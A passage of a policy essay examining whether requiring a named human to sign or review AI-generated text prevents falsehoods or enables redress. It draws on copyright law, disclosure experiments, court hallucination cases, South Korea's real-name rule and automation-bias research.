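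A larger benefit could change his mind, but it would have to be worth more than $4,800 for a post that might earn $40. A government that paid that much for signed posts would get a great many, most of them worthless. It would do better to make him easier to trace. If the chance of finding him rose from 0.2% to 4%, coming forward would add only $1,000 to his expected costs, but the official could then often find him without offering a benefit.

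The comparison doesn't separate honest people from dishonest ones either, because people act on the losses they expect, and the most confident people expect the smallest losses. Suppose a council employee knows that the official took a builder's money. If posting the story under her own name carried a 30% chance of losing $60,000 in wages, her expected loss would be $18,000, far more than the website owner's. Meanwhile, a resident who sincerely believes a story a chatbot made up may see no risk and sign it without being offered anything.

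### How little copyright asks

Even people who want a copyright can have one without telling the public who they are, because registration is optional. The first provision of the U.S. Code's *Copyright registration in general* is headed "Registration permissive". The studio would register its film because it might need to sue someone, but if the website's owner had written his story himself, he would own the copyright without filing anything.

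Those who do apply to register a copyright must give the claimant's name and address under section 409 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. If the work is anonymous or pseudonymous, the application need only give the author's nationality or domicile, not the author's name. The claimant can also be someone other than the author. A writer could assign her copyright to a company, which would then register an anonymous article in its own name and briefly state how it acquired the rights. Some states let people form companies without naming the owners on the public record, so the certificate may lead an official only to a mailing address.

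An author who wants to keep her name private has to plan for it. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Register Copyright Under Pseudonym*, a work is not anonymous if the author's name appears on the copies, even if she wants to keep it out of the registration. The Library of Congress (2022) says that a pseudonymous author may apply under her legal name, her pseudonym or both, and that the application becomes part of the public record.

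Revealing an author's name in the Copyright Office's records replaces the fixed term for pseudonymous works, usually 95 years from publication, with the ordinary term of the author's life plus 70 years. Suppose an author publishes a novel at 30, soon after finishing it, and dies at 80. She would get 120 years of protection under her own name and 95 under a pseudonym. If she died less than 25 years after publication, the pseudonym would have given her the longer term, so the law does not always reward an author for revealing her name. Even when it does, someone posting about town politics under a pseudonym has little reason to care what happens to his rights in the next century.

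US law also has no general rule requiring publishers to credit authors. The Authors Guild (2017) asked Congress to create an express right to be credited. It said that publishers rarely omit a writer's name, except on ghostwritten books, works made for hire and certain other works, but that doing so can seriously harm the writer.

Trademark law does not fill the gap. In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003), a company had reissued a television series as its own product after the series' copyright expired. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under trademark law means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. The 1709 Blog (2017) explains that trademark law therefore cannot force anyone to credit the source of uncopyrighted material. Purely AI-generated text is uncopyrighted, so someone who puts his own name on it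 does not break the trademark rule on origin.

Visual artists have somewhat stronger rights under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990. The U.S. Code's *Rights of certain authors to attribution and integrity* lets the author of a work of visual art claim authorship of it and stop others from using her name as the author of visual art she did not create. A painter whose name appears on a purely AI-generated picture would probably have to rely on some other law, because the Copyright Act's definition of a work of visual art excludes anything that copyright does not protect.

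The U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors, Attribution, and Integrity* reviewed these rules in 2019 and concluded that the mix of federal and state laws still gives important protection. It also suggested ways for Congress to strengthen attribution. Stronger attribution rights would help a writer who wants credit, but would not entitle the official to learn who wrote about her.

### Taking credit and leaving out the machine

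The second premise also assumes that people who claim a text will describe their own part in it accurately. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this assumption in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a blog-like website. Each participant wrote one postcard unaided. For the others, the language model GPT-3 supplied the text, and the participant edited up to 30 words, chose one of three versions or accepted the text as it was. The upload form had an empty field for the author.

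Participants mostly thought the generated postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each of the three methods that used AI, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. Most entered their own names or initials, even on postcards where they had not chosen any of the words. Seventeen of the 30 said that disclosure should not be mandatory. One described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

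In a second study, in December 2022, the researchers replaced the empty field with a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of 96 participants named the AI. When the researchers attributed the postcard to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 named a human other than themselves. The menu probably explains much of the increase in disclosure, although ChatGPT's release on November 30 may also have made people more conscious of AI. A registration form that asks directly whether AI produced part of a work would therefore probably get more accurate answers than one that leaves applicants to volunteer it.

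These participants signed their own names to the text but concealed the AI's role in writing it. That is bad for labeling, but it could be good for the official, who would rather find a real name on a chatbot's text than no name. But a cheerful postcard is unlikely to get anyone sued, so the experiments show only that people will sign AI output when signing it is safe.

One reason to hide the use of AI is that disclosing it can reduce other people's trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use 18% less, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell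 even when the disclosure was worded more gently, including when it explained that a human had reviewed the output. It fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

Choosing whether to disclose AI use is like choosing whether to come forward. Suppose a designer loses 20% of her clients' trust if she discloses, as in the experiment, and would lose 30% (an invented figure) if she were exposed. She does better to keep quiet unless she thinks the chance of exposure is greater than two in three. Schilke and Reimann warn in a follow-up article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, that the loss of trust can encourage concealment and penalize people who comply with disclosure rules.

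The loss may be smaller in journalism. A review of 47 studies, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, found that telling readers AI had produced a news story mostly had no effect, or had effects that depended on the circumstances. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) also found that only some disclosures create a dilemma for news organizations, and that readers want transparency even though it can reduce their trust. A newspaper therefore has less reason than a designer to hide its use of AI, and less to gain from an exemption that lets it do so.

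In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to study how other people judge the user. Participants read about the fictional Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. In some versions Robin had written the post by hand, and in others a language model had produced it. The post contained either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

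Robin got less credit for posts written with a standard language model than for handwritten posts, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error left no usable comparison for Singapore. Using the model did not significantly reduce blame in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more when Robin used it. When the model had been trained on Robin's own earlier writing, Robin got about as much credit as for a handwritten post, but no less blame.

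If these ratings reflect how people react outside a survey, users who admit to relying on a chatbot can expect less praise for good text and no leniency for bad text, so they have less reason to admit it. The ratings also count against using authorship to decide who should be held responsible. Robin had only skimmed the generated post and so would fail the control test, but participants blamed Robin for publishing it. One American said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

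Jason Allen's copyright application did not disclose that he had used Midjourney, an AI image generator. He may not have meant to conceal it, since his use of AI was already in the news and the U.S. Copyright Office had not yet issued its guidance on AI. But the examiner learned about Midjourney only from that coverage, and if the picture had been obscure, Allen might well have received a certificate for the whole image. According to the Office, such a certificate creates a presumption that its facts are correct, including that the named author created the copyrightable material. Stephen Thaler, who openly credited his machine, had received his final refusal seven months before Allen applied. An applicant comparing the two cases would have seen little reason to disclose the use of AI, apart from the penalties for knowingly making a false statement.

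### Where a conditional benefit can work

Defenders of the copyright model can reply that it does bring forward people who want what it offers. The Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI, and it presumably knows AI was used because many applicants disclosed it. The website's owner was never going to apply, but no voluntary scheme reaches everyone.

This is a fair defense of conditional benefits, but it holds only if people want the benefit enough to accept the added risk and have no easier way to get it. Someone must also check their claims, because a valuable benefit attracts people who would rather lie than meet its requirements. Three existing arrangements meet these conditions to very different degrees.

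The exemption from labeling in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act is the weakest of these benefits. It is worth only as much to a publisher as a label would cost. If a label costs a news site $20 in lost readership per article and a proper review costs $50 in an editor's time, the site will add the label and skip the review. If labels often make no difference to readers, as the review of 47 studies suggests, many publishers will make the same choice.

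If labels do drive readers away, a publisher may be tempted to claim a review that never took place. Readers cannot detect this, because an article checked by a human looks the same as one that illegally lacks a label. A regulator would have to ask for the publisher's records, and would probably do so only after a complaint. An owner who expects to abandon a website before a regulator notices it does not need the exemption.

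Publication in a medical journal is a stronger incentive. Researchers need published articles to get jobs and grants, so most will accept the journal's condition that they answer for their work. Editors can refuse an article before anyone relies on it, and an author's university and co-authors make her fairly easy to find. But because researchers want publication so badly, some businesses sell them authorship of articles they did not write. An editor can more easily confirm that an author exists than find out what she contributed or whether a chatbot wrote her discussion section. The journal depends largely on the author to disclose both.

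A court's acceptance of a filing comes closest to meeting both conditions. Someone who wants a judge to order an opponent to pay can get that order only from a court, and Rule 11 requires a signature on the request. The opponent also has a strong motive to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers told the judge that they could not find several of the decisions cited in the other side's filing. This led to the discovery that ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge already had the name of the lawyer who had signed. The court did not have to employ people to check every filing for signs of AI, because the airline was already paying lawyers to read its opponent's filing.

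A post on a town forum has no opponent to check it. The official would be highly motivated to check the false profile, but she sees it only when everyone else does. For the post to be checked before then, somebody would have to stand between the writer and his readers, as an editor or a court clerk does, and withhold something he wants.

The website's owner wants readers and advertising money rather than copyright. An advertising company could refuse to pay him until it had verified his identity, and a forum could refuse to carry links to his site. On the invented figures, he would still not come forward, because $40 in advertising would not make up for $4,800 in added risk. But he would lose the money or the audience, and the false story might no longer be worth producing. The condition would exclude him without making him answerable, and he could look for a company with looser identity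 checks.

It might also keep out the council employee with the true story. The forum could reduce her risk by verifying her name without publishing it and releasing it only under a court order, much as hosting companies do for amateur websites in France. She would still have to trust the forum to keep her name from her employer, and a court to protect her if the official sued.

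## Whether naming a human changes what gets published

Suppose the forum does verify every user's name and keep it on file. The resident might check the story about the builder before posting it, because he knows the official could find him. Or he might post it without checking it, and the official would at least have someone to question. A naming rule can prevent false stories or help victims get redress afterwards, and it may do one without the other.

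### What court filings can show

Court filings seem to be a good test of whether naming a responsible person prevents errors, because someone already has to sign each filing and vouch for its contents. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, usually citations to cases that do not exist. He warns that it does not cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

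The database held 2,334 cases on November 23, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It had held 116 in May 2025. When the *Mata* case made news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

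In the United States, most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 of them in the database on October 12, compared with 587 entries involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Judges' responses have varied widely. The federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded one lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge called for sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Among US lawyers' entries that list a sum of money, the median is $3,000, by Vaquill's count, and the largest is $110,204. In June 2026 another federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered him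 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The growth of the database does not show that signing fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers also have more reason to look for fakes. Courts have begun to admonish them for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) reposted. Suppose lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings one year and 60,000 the next, and the share containing a fake case fell from 2% to 1%. The number of bad filings would triple, from 200 to 600, even though the error rate halved.

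The same caution applies to the recent decline. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. Lawyers had to sign their filings throughout, so the signature requirement alone doesn't explain the rise or the fall, though growing fear of sanctions may have contributed to the fall. Some errors may also be escaping notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) points to false quotations and misstatements of law, which are harder to detect than an invented case.

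A more basic problem is the lack of unsigned filings to compare with the signed ones, since people without lawyers must sign too. A change in what the signature certifies would make a better test. Florida has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Researchers could compare filings there before and after the change with filings in states that kept their old rules.

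The database shows that signing their filings does not stop some lawyers from misusing AI. In December 2025, a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified counsel and ordered an audit of all past filings. The lawyers had attended training, and Charlotin notes that the court identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI.

The evidence on redress is better, because a judge who finds a fake citation knows whom to question. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. That gives lawyers a reason to explain themselves, but it does not guarantee a proper correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist, then removed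 the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried something close to the forum's policy on a national scale. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their public boards. Users could still post under nicknames, but the site had to keep their details until six months after the post came down. The rule covered 37 websites in 2008 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea, the rule was meant to make people more careful and to have a wrongdoer's identity on record in advance so that victims could get redress.

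In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) measured the first effect on two discussion forums. One let people use nicknames, while the other, run by a newspaper, already displayed real names. The researchers counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule took effect, and repeated the count for the same period of 2006, when there was no such rule.

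| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter when the rule took effect, and the decline was still visible over six months. But swearing on the real-name forum had fallen by about a quarter in 2006 without any new rule, so part of the nickname forum's decline may be ordinary fluctuation. Most large Korean sites had also been checking identities at sign-up before 2007, so if the rule reduced swearing, it may have done so partly by reminding people that the authorities could already trace them.

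Other studies found weaker effects. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found that slander and swearing fell in replies but not in the original posts, and that people posted less and deleted more. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), a study by the Korean regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points in a year, from 13.9% of messages in 2007.

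Rudeness is also a poor measure of the official's problem, since a chatbot can politely accuse her of taking a bribe. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), a legal study closer to her complaint, judged the rule "relatively ineffective" at reducing online libel.

The drawbacks were easier to see. Sites that had collected users' identities became attractive to hackers, and one company leaked the personal information of more than 35 million people. In 2009, YouTube turned off uploads and comments for South Korea rather than verify users, but people got around this by changing their country setting. Foreigners and Koreans abroad without a resident registration number often could not post at all.

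The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down on August 23, 2012. It accepted both aims, but held that the state could pursue them in ways that restricted speech less. Investigators could often trace a poster through an IP address, websites could remove illegal posts, and victims could sue. Someone determined to hide could also use another person's name and registration number. The judges thought the rule would deter lawful criticism, and noted that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts.

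However, the court later voted five to four to uphold identity checks on boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. A council might therefore be able to require identity checks on its own website, even though a privately run forum could not.

### Experiments on checking a machine's work

The Korean studies cannot show whether a person who expects to answer for a text checks it more carefully. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested something closer to this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Their participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from automation bias, the tendency to trust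 an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

The result suggests that accountability can improve checking, at least when people must answer for accuracy. But the participants could compare the aid's advice with instruments in front of them, whereas someone reading a chatbot's story about a builder has to find the evidence.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment where 180 people made decisions with AI advice under different incentive schemes. The paper argues that people's systematic overreliance on AI comes from badly aligned incentives and is not just a personal failing. This supports changing how reviewers are rewarded for careful work, but rewarding correct answers is different from requiring reviewers to explain their mistakes.

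*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants using a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A reviewer with such a tool might be more willing to sign the work without judging it any more accurately.

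Making work easier to check can still help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that people engaged more with the task when verification took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. It objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". It also cautions that nearly all its evidence predates agents that work on long tasks.

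None of these experiments put people's names on published AI text and counted the falsehoods. A lawmaker who expects a named editor to prevent errors is extrapolating from studies in which people watched simulated instruments or checked an agent's work. That is reasonable for an editor who can check a short article, but much less so for one nominally in charge of an agent that posts all night.

### The moral crumple zone

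The editor in charge of such an agent may get the blame for harm they had little chance to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

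One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that public attention focused on them and largely overlooked the design of the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

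Germany's "sitting editors" took the punishment for other people's articles by arrangement, but a moral crumple zone can also form without anyone planning it. Suppose a company adds a human reviewer to reassure its customers. The system produces more each month, and the reviewer keeps approving its output. When a false story gets through, it carries her name. The public may be quick to accept that she is to blame, given how readily survey participants blamed people for publishing a chatbot's text.

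Most lawyers who file fake citations are not good examples, since they chose to use the tool and could have looked up the cases, but their circumstances still matter. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support. The figure does not prove that small firms are more careless, because she did not compare it with their share of all filings.

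A recent Delaware case comes closer to Elish's idea. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but sanctioned only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Holding him responsible without sanctioning him seems about right, given how little time he had to check the brief.

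### Time, authority and competence

To be fair to the person named, a rule would have to ensure that she had enough time to check the content. Suppose a news site's agent writes 400 posts a day and each takes ten minutes to check. One editor working eight hours could check 48 of them, and the other 352 would be published under her name without her having read them.

More accurate systems will not necessarily solve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss errors when errors are rare, so accurate output can be harder to verify. Higher volume can also cancel out the gain. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half. The news site would have to publish less, hire more editors or accept that some posts have no real reviewer.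 Matthias's objection to expert checkers applies here, because a company that must pay someone to read everything loses much of the saving that made the agent attractive.

She would also need authority to refuse. Sweden's responsible editor can keep an article out of the paper, but a reviewer whose manager expects 400 approvals by five o'clock can't refuse in practice, even if the rules allow it. Someone who answers for an agent also needs authority over the agent itself. If the resident's agent accuses the official every morning, that person must be able to change its instructions or shut it off, not just delete each post.

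Competence means knowing both the subject and how the system tends to fail. A self-represented litigant has full authority over his own filing, but may not know how to check whether a case is real. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But choosing a qualified person is not enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overreliance also has motivational and organizational causes, which the organization using the system controls. Yet the Act gives the system's provider the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias.

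Defenders of named-person rules can reply that the company should be liable even when a person is named. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in Willison (2026), argue that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers and should be equally liable when it uses AI. The reviewer would then have to explain the false profile and get it corrected, while the company paid the damages.

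This arrangement also makes the company, which decides how much time reviewers get, responsible for paying damages. If an unchecked article carries a 1% chance of a $20,000 judgment, and a $50 review would remove most of that risk, the company has good reason to fund the review. Protecting the reviewer from damages doesn't necessarily make her careless. Participants in a study by Skitka and her colleagues made fewer errors when they had to account for their performance, even though they faced no risk of being sued.

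Making a company liable does not by itself stop the blame from moving back to the individual. In the Delaware case about the missing quotations, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and spared his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. This was not unfair to him, since he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. But a publisher could point to similar training while giving a junior editor 400 posts to approve, and could dismiss her when one of them was false. A legislature could guard against this by barring the publisher from shifting any of the cost to her unless it proves that she had the time and authority to refuse the post.
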